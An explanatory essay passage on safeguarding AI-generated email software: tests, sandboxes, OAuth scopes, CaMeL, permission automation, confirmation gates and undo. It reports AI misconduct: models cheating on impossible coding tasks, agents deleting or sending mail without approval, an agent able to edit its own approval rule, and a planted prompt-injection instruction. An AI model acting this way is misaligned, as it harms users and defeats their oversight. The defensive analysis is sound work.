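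It is hard to know what a test should expect when the request was ambiguous. If the model took "my landlord, Lee" to mean any sender whose name contains "lee", it may write one test in which a message from Lee appears and another in which a message from Sam does not. The faulty page passes both tests because they come from the same misunderstanding as the code. If a different model wrote the tests, it might avoid some of the first one's mistakes, but it still wouldn't have Lee's email address.

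Asking the model to review its own work seems to achieve little. In Deng and colleagues' repeated requests, the vulnerability returned in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%) with a short, plain prompt. With an added instruction to review the changes, it returned in 50 (23.8%), a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced the number to 23 (11.0%), perhaps because it gave the agent a higher standard. Across all setups, the agent had acknowledged the risk but left it in the code in 90 of the 434 runs where the vulnerability returned.

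A model can also write code that passes the tests without doing the job. Anthropic checks for this by showing the model some tests and withholding others that differ slightly. Opus 4.6 never produced code that passed only the visible tests, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 3% of problems. But Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of the impossible programming tasks that Anthropic gave it, and on 23% when the prompt told it to report the problem instead. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence when the test may be wrong, and a test that a model wrote from a vague request may well be wrong.

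### Tests as a statement of what the user wants

The tenant does know which Lee is the landlord, so one solution is to let the tenant judge the tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced a tool called TiCoder that does this, and *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) developed the method further. Applied to the tenant's page, it would work like this:

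1. The model writes several versions of the page and a set of possible tests.
2. The software runs every version on every test and looks for tests on which the versions disagree. Some show a message from Ashlee, for example, and others leave it out.
3. It picks the most useful test and asks the tenant, "Should this message from Ashlee appear on the page?"
4. The tenant answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the situation should never arise. After a "no", the tenant can also supply the correct result.
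5. The software discards the versions that contradict the answer and chooses another question.

The tenant never has to read any code. The six open choices in the original request allowed 64 programs, and if each answer ruled out half of those remaining, six answers would leave one. Real questions won't always divide the programs in half. For example, the order of sending and archiving matters only when one of them fails, so the software would have to simulate a failure before it could ask about the order.

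The approved tests are also useful when the program changes later. If the tenant asks for a larger font the next day, the software can rerun them on the new version to check that Ashlee's messages still don't appear.

TiCoder's main weakness is that it asks the user only about cases where the generated versions of a program disagree. If every version reads just the first 100 unread messages, they all give the same wrong count, and TiCoder asks nothing. The evidence is also limited. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, but they were working on short benchmark problems. A tenant might find the questions easier, because they concern familiar messages, or might click "yes" just to finish sooner.

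### A dry run on a copy of the mailbox

A dry run means running a program so that it lists the changes it would make without making them. The simplest way is to replace the commands that change things. When the page tries to send a reply, a substitute command writes "would send to Ashlee" in a list and does nothing else. This works for a button that sends one message and archives another, but it fails when a later step depends on an earlier change:

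```
while there is unread mail from Lee:
    take the first such message
    mark it as read and archive it
```

Substitute commands leave the first message unread, so the script keeps finding it and never stops. On a copy of the mailbox, the script actually marks and archives each message and finishes normally. The tester can then compare the copy with the original to get a complete list of differences, as in Agent-Diff. The sandbox holding the copy must have no connection to the real mail service, or the script could send real emails during the test.

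The imitation Gmail in ClawsBench is close to what this requires, because it can save its whole state before a run and restore it later. But Li, Choe and colleagues filled it with invented mail to test models, not with a user's own messages. An accurate copy is also hard to build. When they compared their five services with the real ones, they found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and recorded 65 peculiarities. The imitations still leave out delays, simultaneous use and limits on how many requests a program may make. If the tenant's page treats a refused request as an empty inbox, it will look correct on such a copy and fail on the real account. Simulators for such problems exist, and The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports growing demand from companies for software that tests AI-written apps against network problems and other disasters.

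A dry run also makes it less important to know the exact right answer. The tester can set a few limits that apply whatever the page is supposed to display: every reply goes to Lee's address, each click sends at most one message, and the program deletes nothing and creates no filters. A list of 4,000 changes is too long for a tenant to read in full, but a short program can check it against these limits. This checking program doesn't rely on the model that wrote the page, so it doesn't inherit that model's misunderstandings. But it can catch only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to forbid.

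The result also depends on what the copy contains and which buttons the tester presses. Testers can cover some of the mail that could arrive later by adding awkward messages to the copy, such as one from a second Lee and one to all six flats. If the page calls a model to write its replies, the dry run shows only one possible reply, and the text may differ when the tenant clicks the real button.

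## Permissions: limiting what generated software can reach

Some faults will get past testing and reach the real mailbox, where permissions limit the damage they can do. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. A page that lists Lee's unread mail has to read messages, but it does not need to send or delete them or see the tenant's calendar.

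Summer Yue asked her agent only to suggest what to delete, which requires just read access. If the agent's access token had been read-only, the mail service would have refused every deletion, whether or not the model still had her instruction to wait, because the service checks permissions on its own computers.

Least privilege does much less to prevent false reports. A read-only page can still show "No unread mail from Lee" when there are three unread messages. A mail permission also limits only what the page can do in the mail service. If the model has added an outside error-logging service to the page, the page could send the text of Lee's emails there whenever an error occurs, and Gmail would detect only ordinary reading.

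### How Gmail grants access

After the tenant approves, Google issues a token that carries the scopes the app asked for. In generated software, the model may have chosen those scopes. The app attaches the token to each request, and Gmail rejects any request that the scopes don't cover. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained* notes that "a read-only token can't send, even if your code tries."

Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can. These are the ones that matter most for the tenant's page:

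| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the text |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | Send email |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send email |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write, send and change messages, but not delete them permanently at once |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters |
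| `https://mail.google.com/` | Do everything, including immediate permanent deletion |

Some limits are useful. A page that only counts Lee's unread messages could work with only the `gmail.metadata` scope. On the real Gmail, a token without the settings scope would have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from creating the permanent filters it made in ClawsBench.

Other limits are too loose for the tenant. According to Nylas' *Google OAuth scopes*, an app needs at least `gmail.modify` to change a message, and archiving counts as a change. So the narrowest permission that lets the page archive Lee's email also lets it email anybody and move the whole inbox to the trash. None of these scopes can restrict the page to one sender or recipient.

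A generated script may request even broader access if it uses IMAP, an older and very common way for programs to read mail. Google's *Restricted Scopes* places any use of IMAP under the full-mailbox scope, so a script that only lists messages could have permission to delete them all.

Google's ranking of scopes is also a poor guide to the harm a mistake could do. It places `gmail.readonly` in its strictest category, "restricted", and `gmail.send` one step lower, in "sensitive". This makes sense for privacy, because a mailbox holds years of private information, but a program with only `gmail.readonly` access can't send a message to the wrong person.

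### Why Gmail can't limit an app to drafts

No scope on Google's list limits the page to drafting replies for the tenant to send from Gmail, which would be a natural compromise. The drafting scope, `gmail.compose`, also permits sending. So does the narrower version for Gmail add-ons, which works only while the user is interacting with the add-on. `gmail.insert` lets a program add emails to the mailbox, but Google does not describe it as a way to manage drafts.

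Another program therefore has to enforce the limit. It would sit between the page and Gmail, keep the token, and accept only certain requests:

```
allowed = ["read message", "create draft"]

when the page sends a request:
    if request.operation is not in allowed:
        refuse it
    else:
        pass it to Gmail with the stored token
```

The token could still be used to send mail, but not by the page, which never holds it. This works only if the intermediary runs where the generated code can't change it or read its memory. A "never send" line in the page itself would protect much less, since the model could drop it while making an unrelated change the tenant asked for, such as a larger font.

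The intermediary can also enforce rules that Gmail's scopes can't express, such as allowing replies only to Lee's address. But an intermediary that stores powerful tokens for many users also creates a new risk.

### A sandbox with read-only mail

The software developer Martin Fowler describes a simpler arrangement in *Agentic Email* (2026). Someone he spoke to keeps an email agent in a sandbox, with read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent writes its proposed replies and other actions to a text file, which a person reviews. The file is plain text because a formatted page could hide instructions.

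Fowler's main concern is attackers. An agent that reads strangers' emails, holds private information and can contact the outside world could follow an instruction planted in an email and send that information out. Blocking outside contact breaks this combination, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta". It also contains many mistakes that involve no attacker. If the tenant's software mistakes Ashlee for Lee, it writes a wrongly addressed draft to a file, and the tenant will probably see Ashlee's name when opening the Gmail conversation to paste the reply.

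Fowler acknowledges that this restriction makes the software less convenient. The tenant loses the button that replies and archives, and copying each reply by hand may take almost as long as writing it. This is a small loss for someone who gets two emails a week from a landlord, but it removes much of the reason to use the software for someone who gets two hundred emails a day.

The sandbox is also easier to build for a generated program than for an agent. A separate program can copy mail into the sandbox, where the generated program can sort it without a network connection. An agent needs a language model at every step, so either the model has to run on the same computer or the sandbox needs a connection to the company that provides the model.

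### Choosing from prebuilt components

Instead of restricting what generated code can reach, a developer can stop the model from writing code. In a component-only interface, the model chooses from buttons, lists and other parts that the developers of the host application have already built. A developer's blog post, *Designing Generative UI Systems* (2026), explains the idea in detail. The model produces a description made of plain data, and the host checks it before drawing anything. For the tenant, the description might be:

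```
{
  "type": "messageList",
  "show": {"unread": true, "senderName": "lee"},
  "buttons": [
    {"label": "Reply and archive", "action": "reply_then_archive"}
  ]
}
```

The host looks up `messageList` and `reply_then_archive` in its list of approved parts and runs its own code for each. If the model's output names an action that isn't on the list, such as the post's example `delete_all_users`, nothing happens. Google's A2UI, an open format released in December 2025, works the same way. An agent sends a description of an interface, and the app displays it using components from its own catalogue.

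This would remove many of the faults in the tenant's page. The host's developers can write the message list once and make sure it fetches every page of results. Their reply button can send the reply, wait for Gmail to confirm, and only then archive the message and display "Replied". As with ordinary software, many other people would also use the button and could find its remaining bugs.

But `"senderName": "lee"` is a valid setting, and it could still match Ashlee. The host can prevent this by accepting only full addresses and having the tenant choose Lee from a list of people who have written to them. Developers have to foresee this problem, since checking the description's format will not reveal it.

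They also have to decide which settings to leave to the model. In the post's example of a refund button, the description includes `requiresConfirmation: true`. If the host relied on that setting, the model could remove the check by leaving the line out. The host should decide for itself which actions need the user's approval.

Component-only interfaces can do only what somebody has built. Google's Generative UI can create an interactive page about fractals because it writes new code, which a mail app limited to twelve components could not do. This limit may be acceptable for mail, because people mostly want to read, search, reply to, file and delete messages. The post is based on design experience and reports no measurements, so it is unclear how many errors the approach prevents.

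### Permissions for one task

A developer who wants to keep generated code can narrow its permissions to the request at hand. For the tenant's page, an intermediary could enforce a list like this:

```
read:     messages from lee_address
send:     to lee_address only, one message per click
archive:  messages from lee_address
expires:  at midnight
```

Under these rules, an attempt to reply to Ashlee or archive her message would fail, even though the page's code still confused her with Lee. The page also couldn't display her message under Lee's name, because it wouldn't receive the message.

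*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why phone permissions don't suit agents well. A phone app can ask for access when the user installs it, because its developers know what it will need. But an agent's needs often become clear halfway through a task. It could ask each time, but a single flight booking may involve several pieces of personal data, and people tire of answering.

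A finished program falls somewhere between the two. Its code usually shows which Gmail operations it can call, so a checker could list them before the first run and compare them with the request. If the tenant asked only to see mail and the code contains a command to send it, either the code or the permission is wrong. An agent's steps can't be listed in advance because the model chooses them as it runs.

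Deciding who should write the list is harder. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose that a model write a policy for each task using only trusted information, and that ordinary code enforce it. This keeps an attacker's email from influencing the rules, but it doesn't help if the model misunderstands the tenant. A rule that allows replies to "any sender whose name contains lee" would let Ashlee through, just as a test written from the same misunderstanding would. The address in the list has to come from the tenant or a source the tenant has checked, such as an address book entry.

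### Tracking where data came from

A program can have permission for each step and still combine the steps badly. For example, it may be allowed to read a confidential email from the housing adviser and to send a reply to Lee, but it should not copy the adviser's email into the reply. Preventing this requires tracking data as it moves through the program.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced a system called CaMeL for this purpose in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the tenant writes, "Send my flatmate Sam the date of the boiler visit from Lee's latest email", and gives both addresses. One model sees this request but none of the mail, and writes a short program:

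```
mail = latest_email(sender = lee_address)
date = extract(mail.text, "date of the boiler visit")
send_email(to = sam_address, text = "Boiler visit: " + date)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program line by line. It fetches Lee's email and records where the text came from. For the second line, it calls another model, which reads the email and returns a date. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything. The interpreter records that the date came from Lee's email and that Sam's address came from the tenant.

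Before sending the email, the interpreter checks its rules, one of which might require the recipient's address to come from the tenant. Sam's address does, so the email goes out. If the program had instead taken the address from the text of Lee's email, the interpreter would have stopped or prompted the tenant.

If an attacker writes "forward everything to this address" in an email, the instruction reaches only the model without tools. That model could return a false date, but it couldn't add a step to the program. This separation also helps with some accidental errors. If Lee ends a message with "please delete this once you've read it", CaMeL won't delete it, because the program contains no step for deleting messages. A rule that lets only the housing adviser and the tenant receive the adviser's emails would also stop the program from accidentally quoting them to Lee. These rules are in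 code outside the model, so context compaction can't remove them.

CaMeL protects much less against a program that produces a wrong result through permitted actions. If Lee's email mentions both a cancelled visit and a new one, the second model may extract the cancelled date, and the program will send it to Sam. If the program looks up "lee" in the address book and finds Ashlee, her address may pass the check because it comes from a trusted source. An address that the first model made up could pass too, because CaMeL treats a program as trusted if the model that wrote it has read only the user's request.

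Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, or about one-twelfth fewer. Requests such as "do what Lee asks in his latest email" are particularly difficult, because the steps depend on an email that the planning model can't read.

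That seems a reasonable trade-off for protection against attackers who are trying to steal mail. It is harder to judge whether CaMeL is worth using against accidental errors alone, because the tests did not measure how many of those it prevented. For a page that only exchanges messages with Lee, a rule limiting replies to Lee's address would probably do more good with less effort.

### Letting a model make the decisions

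Narrow permissions require people to make many decisions, and they may start approving everything to make the requests stop. Two studies from November 2025 examined whether a language model could decide for them.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States. Each participant wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences, either in a form or by talking to a chatbot. They then decided whether to let popular Android apps use resources such as the camera, contacts and calendar. Some requests named only the app and the resource, while others described a situation, such as pressing a button to phone a driver. GPT-4o decided the same requests after reading the participant's statement.

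The model agreed with 70.42% of the participants' 14,682 decisions when it was given their statements of personal preferences and 66.49% when it was not, so the statements helped only a little on average. Refusing every request would have matched about 56% of the decisions. Results varied widely between people. The personalised model agreed with one participant 22% of the time and with another every time. It did worst where people's statements contradicted their choices.

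The personalised model was more permissive than the participant in 10.43% of cases and more restrictive in 19.15%. The 10.43% looks more worrying as a share of the requests that participants refused, because the model would have granted nearly one in five of those (10.43 ÷ 56).

However, participants aren't always right. The researchers included some permission requests that an app clearly didn't need, and participants refused only 55% of them. The researchers also showed participants some of the model's decisions with its reasons. When participants had disagreed with the model, they accepted its choice 49% of the time. They accepted it in 60% of cases where the model had refused a request they had allowed, but in only 27% of cases where its choice was more permissive than theirs. Groschupp and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the model's reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

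The study also tried letting the model decide only when it was confident. With confidence thresholds of 100% for approvals and 50% for refusals, the model handled 64.3% of requests and never granted anything the participant had refused. The study's other figures suggest that the model approved almost nothing under this setting. Across all requests, it refused about 65%, nearly the same share as it handled here. About 70% of those refusals matched the participant's answer, which is also the accuracy reported for this setting. The result therefore shows that a model can take over many refusals, but provides very little evidence about whether it can safely approve anything.

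Wu and colleagues studied agents directly, though still in imagined situations. They recruited 205 people in the United States, removed two for invalid answers, and asked the other 203 to help train a fictional personal assistant. The scenarios involved tools for email, travel, banking and other everyday tasks. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

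The researchers then gave a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, each person's earlier answers and details such as age and trust in AI, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. It was 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, but automating only those would leave the user to decide the other 74.1%.

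Without past decisions to draw on, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than the 69% that approving everything would have achieved. Earlier answers to between one and four queries raised it to 77.7%. A new user of generated software has no such history and so should not expect the headline accuracy.

The test also left out the hardest decisions, because it counted only "always share" and "never share" answers. In more than half of the answers about data the task needed, people asked the assistant to check again next time. When email tools handled work tasks, 54% of the answers were "yes, but ask me next time" and 28% were "always share". A model that predicts the "always" and "never" answers well may still make decisions that people wanted to make themselves.

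The following table gives the results per 100 requests, rounded. The two studies covered different things, so their rows shouldn't be used to compare models.

| Study and setting | Questions left to the user | Granted, though the user refused | Refused, though the user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groschupp and colleagues, model decides everything | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Groschupp and colleagues, full confidence needed to approve | 36 | 0 | 19 |
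| Wu and colleagues, model decides everything | 0 | 5 | 10 |

For a music app that requests the user's favourite bands, it might be acceptable to make five or ten unwanted grants to spare the user 100 questions. It isn't acceptable for sending mail, because one wrong grant could cover every message the page sends afterwards. Neither study tested permission to send or delete. Wrong refusals are annoying, but the tenant will usually notice that the page doesn't work and can correct them.

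The results therefore support using a model only to refuse permissions. It could refuse those the task plainly doesn't need, such as camera access for a mail page, and leave the tenant to decide on any that would let the page send or delete. This saves less effort than full automation, but it limits the model to decisions where mistakes are easiest to correct.

People need some help with these decisions. When participants in Wu and colleagues' study mistakenly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. The tenant could easily make the same mistake with a generated app, because the permission window shows what the app requests but not whether its code needs it.

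### What remains after access ends

Least privilege also means that access should end when the task does, but ending it may achieve less than the user expects. In August 2026, Claire Vo complained that Instinct, an invitation-only AI agent she was testing, sent her a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account. According to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), the bot told her that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

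That explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence, like the OpenClaw agent's account of itself. The AI Downside rightly notes that the summary doesn't prove Instinct was still collecting new mail. An email in the summary that arrived after Vo disconnected would have been strong evidence that some form of access remained, but stored copies could explain a summary that contained only older mail.

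Another tester, Peter Yang, reported that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until its developers responded to public complaints by adding a tool for it. A third, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, disconnected her email because Instinct had sent a message, which she called "innocuous", without checking with her first. Disconnecting could prevent further messages but could not undo the one already sent.

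The company later told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously, Captain Compliance reports, but that doesn't explain what happened to Vo's mail. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, allows the company to use information it collects to "provide, develop, and improve the Services". The AI Downside reports that in its terms the company also claims a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store users' material and train models on it. That could be a lot of material, since Instinct can use data including messages, calendars, audio, location and screen data, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*.

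When a user disconnects an app, Google stops accepting its token, so the app can't make further requests to Gmail. Google can't erase data the app has already copied to its own storage. The user has to ask the app's operator to delete that data, and has little means of checking whether the operator has done so.

Generated software can leave copies of mail in places such as the user's browser, the app's hosting service and the records of any model that summarised the mail. The tenant might reopen a Claude Code page, see the saved responses and wrongly conclude that disconnecting had failed.

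The surest way to reduce the data left behind after disconnecting is to copy less of it. If the intermediary gives the page only Lee's messages, perhaps thirty emails remain, whereas a page that downloads the whole inbox and then picks out Lee's messages may leave years of the tenant's correspondence.

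## Confirmation, preview and undo

Permissions can limit the tenant's page to writing to Lee, but they can't settle whether the tenant wants Lee to get this particular reply. Only the tenant can decide that, so the software has to ask. A confirmation gate is a check outside the model and the generated program that blocks an action until the user approves it. The approval protects the user only if four things are true:

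- Something outside the model and the generated program enforces the wait.
- The question shows the real effect of the action.
- The software carries out exactly the action that the user approved.
- The user has the time and the knowledge to judge it.

### Testing a confirmation

Writing "Ask me first" in a prompt does not enforce confirmation, because nothing stops a model that ignores the instruction or loses it, as Summer Yue's agent may have done. Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, point out that a prompt can include an instruction not to act without confirmation, but only code can reject the action. They also warn about agents that can edit their own settings. If the approval rule is in an ordinary file and the agent has a general file-editing tool, it can change the rule without triggering the approval check.

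A confirmation can also misstate the effect. Suppose the tenant's page has a button labelled "Archive", but the model has mistakenly attached Gmail's permanent-delete command to it. The page shows its own dialog, "Archive this message?", and the tenant clicks "Yes" and loses the message. The same model wrote the dialog and the mistake, so the dialog was never an independent check. The host, meaning the application that runs the generated page, should draw the dialog instead, using the request the page has actually made:

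```
when the page requests a change to the mailbox:
    hold the request
    look up the message it refers to
    show: "Permanently delete 'Boiler visit' from Lee?"
    if the user approves:
        pass the held request to Gmail
    else:
        discard it
```

An accurate confirmation dialog can still fail to tell the user what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect. One such command was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

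The effect may also depend on earlier steps. Suppose the tenant tells an agent to send the housing adviser only the dates of Lee's repair visits. The agent copies the full emails, including the tenant's bank details, into a file called `repairs.csv` and then asks, "Send repairs.csv to the adviser?" The file name and recipient are correct, but the dialog doesn't show that the file contains bank details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a review screen designed for this problem. The software records which data went into each file. Before a file is sent, the screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact transfer and a sentence linking them, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." In the paper's scenarios, planted instructions caused the problem, but an agent could also produce the same file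 by mistake.

The software may do something other than what an accurate dialog described, for instance if it picks a message by its place in a list that has since changed, or writes the reply only after the user approves. The gate above avoids both problems if the held request contains the message's identifier, the recipients and the full text. If any of these change, the user has to approve the request again. For the same reason, approval to archive twelve messages from Lee shouldn't cover a thirteenth that arrives later. "Always allow" removes this condition, because the user approves actions that the software hasn't proposed yet.

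The tenant has to understand what they are confirming. They can easily recognise Ashlee's address but probably won't understand "remove label INBOX", which is how a program archives a message in Gmail. They also need time to answer. If a request reaches the tenant's phone during a meeting and the action goes ahead after ten seconds without an answer, the tenant hasn't confirmed it. When nobody answers, the gate should leave the mailbox unchanged.

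### How current products ask

Claude's default for sending email changed in the autumn of 2026. In September, Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explained that Claude asked by default before sending, replying to or forwarding any email. An update on 22 October to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model classes actions as acceptable or risky. Claude can send emails without asking unless this model classes the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Users who want to see every email first have to choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

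Claude can't permanently delete an email through its Gmail connection. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists tools to send, label, filter and trash messages, but none to delete them permanently. Claude in Chrome, which operates websites through the browser, could in principle click Gmail's "Delete forever" button, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits permanent deletion, including emptying the trash, in every mode. The missing tool is probably the stronger protection, because a model can't call a tool that doesn't exist, whereas in the browser the model or another check has to recognise what a button does before it can refuse to click. The guide also advises people to watch closely, or switch to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

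ChatGPT lets users choose which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the options. "Always ask" requires approval for reading as well as for changes, while "Allow read actions" requires it only for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" applies when no other setting overrides it, and sensitive actions may then need approval or fail. Some accounts can also choose "Allow all actions". In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details" to see the exact text of a test email, then clicked "Allow" to send it. A user in a hurry could presumably click "Allow" without opening the details.

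Google's wording is looser. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* states that some tasks in the agent's browser "may require your confirmation", so users can't predict from it which tasks will wait. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that Spark hands certain browser actions over to the user. The page's example tasks include archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Archiving is easy to reverse, but to reverse the unsubscribing, the user may have to find and rejoin each list.

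Agents have these controls, but generated pages don't automatically include them. Once the tenant has signed in to a web app built in AI Studio, Gmail will accept every email the app's token allows. If the tenant wants to confirm each reply before it is sent, the app's host or an intermediary has to provide that step.

### How often people catch a wrong action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand deserved a refusal.

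In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

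Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these results, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. Everyone judged twelve requests, six of which broke the user's rules.

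| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving people more facts produced the largest improvement. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the estimated difference between the last two screens (7.9 percentage points after adjustment) is uncertain and could be zero. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused slightly more harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from greater suspicion.

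The volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests with the simplest screen, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. A mailbox is more like Anthropic's test in this respect, because most actions a mail program proposes are fine.

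People may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that twelve people who used AI in their everyday lives could describe lapses in their supervision but often didn't recognise them at the time. Watching an agent work, instead of approving its actions, is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants supervising agents that operate websites described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Supervision still helped people avoid manipulative websites, largely because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected.

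### Whether a classifier should replace the user

Handing the decision to a classifier looks sensible if it catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

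The classifier does less well on the errors that matter most here, where Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases of this, it missed 17%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A request to "clear out my old emails" is open to the same mistake. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier.

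Anthropic's incident log also includes a mistake similar to the Ashlee one. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic designed the classifier to block such guesses, but that version receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results of those calls. This keeps hostile text in an email from influencing the classifier, but it also prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent found a name in a search or made it up.

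A misdirected reply would be difficult for such a classifier to catch. A command to erase a disk looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but an email about a boiler to `a.grant@example.com` looks ordinary. The classifier has no information showing that the address belongs to the tenant's colleague, whereas the tenant would probably recognise it at once. Anthropic's 89% is therefore weak evidence about wrong recipients, and a person who sees the address could easily do better.

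### Fewer and better questions

People who tire of prompts often turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved actions the user had set the software to approve automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Twenty approved replies may therefore not show that the tenant wants the product to stop asking.

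The usual answer is to ask less often, group related actions into one question and save the most demanding questions for the most harmful actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends recording low-risk steps and checking them later, and requiring a preview or explicit approval for actions such as deleting data or sending messages to outsiders. Claude Code grades actions in a similar way. In Auto mode, it can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, and the user can review the edits later. Other actions go to the classifier.

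Some evidence supports this approach. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently pay attention to some questions. But users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. The fall from 17% to 5% in the testers' refusals also suggests that fewer prompts would help, although Anthropic didn't test a version with fewer prompts.

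Code can decide whether to allow some actions without asking the user. Hossain and colleagues had their record-keeping software block any action that it couldn't trace or that broke the user's stated rule. In simulated tasks with planted instructions, two small models carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 runs without the block and in 13 of 240 with it. The block slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks the models completed, from 214 of 240 to 206. When records were incomplete, however, the software also stopped many legitimate actions. Hossain and colleagues suggest referring these unclear cases to the user, with an explanation of what is missing.

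For an inbox cleanup, the program could prepare one list instead of asking 300 times. A list of 300 subject lines would be nearly as tiring, so ordinary code could group it:

```
Archive 300 messages?
  274  newsletters, from 31 senders
   19  receipts
    7  from people you have written to    [show all 7]
```

The tenant can approve the newsletters quickly and read the last seven, where Lee's promise about the deposit is most likely to be. The grouping should use facts from the mailbox, such as whether the tenant has ever written to the sender. If a model decides which messages are "unimportant", the preview can contain the same mistake the tenant is supposed to catch.

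Bulk actions deserve this care because one wrong click can affect hundreds of messages. Kunkel and Doosthosseini argue in a November 2026 position paper that bulk actions should need stronger confirmation than actions on a single item. They present a working prototype but no user study, so the proposal is untested. They leave it to future work to measure unintended actions and the effectiveness of confirmation.

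Their prototype, an assistant in the chat application Chat AI, changes conversations, settings and stored memories, not mail. The model can only propose a change. The application shows a card with the item, its old and new values where available, and a button to accept. One card can cover several changes, or a setting applied to every conversation, and it lists each change. That is a good preview, but the user still has to accept the whole card at once. A stronger version for mail might archive ten messages first, let the tenant look at the result and then ask before archiving the other 290.

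### Which mail actions the user can reverse

Undo matters because people will approve some mistakes however good the questions are. How much it helps depends on the action:

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a label | Yes, with a record of the earlier labels | Undo button |
| Archive | Yes, but the user may not notice that a message has gone | Undo button, and a grouped list for many messages |
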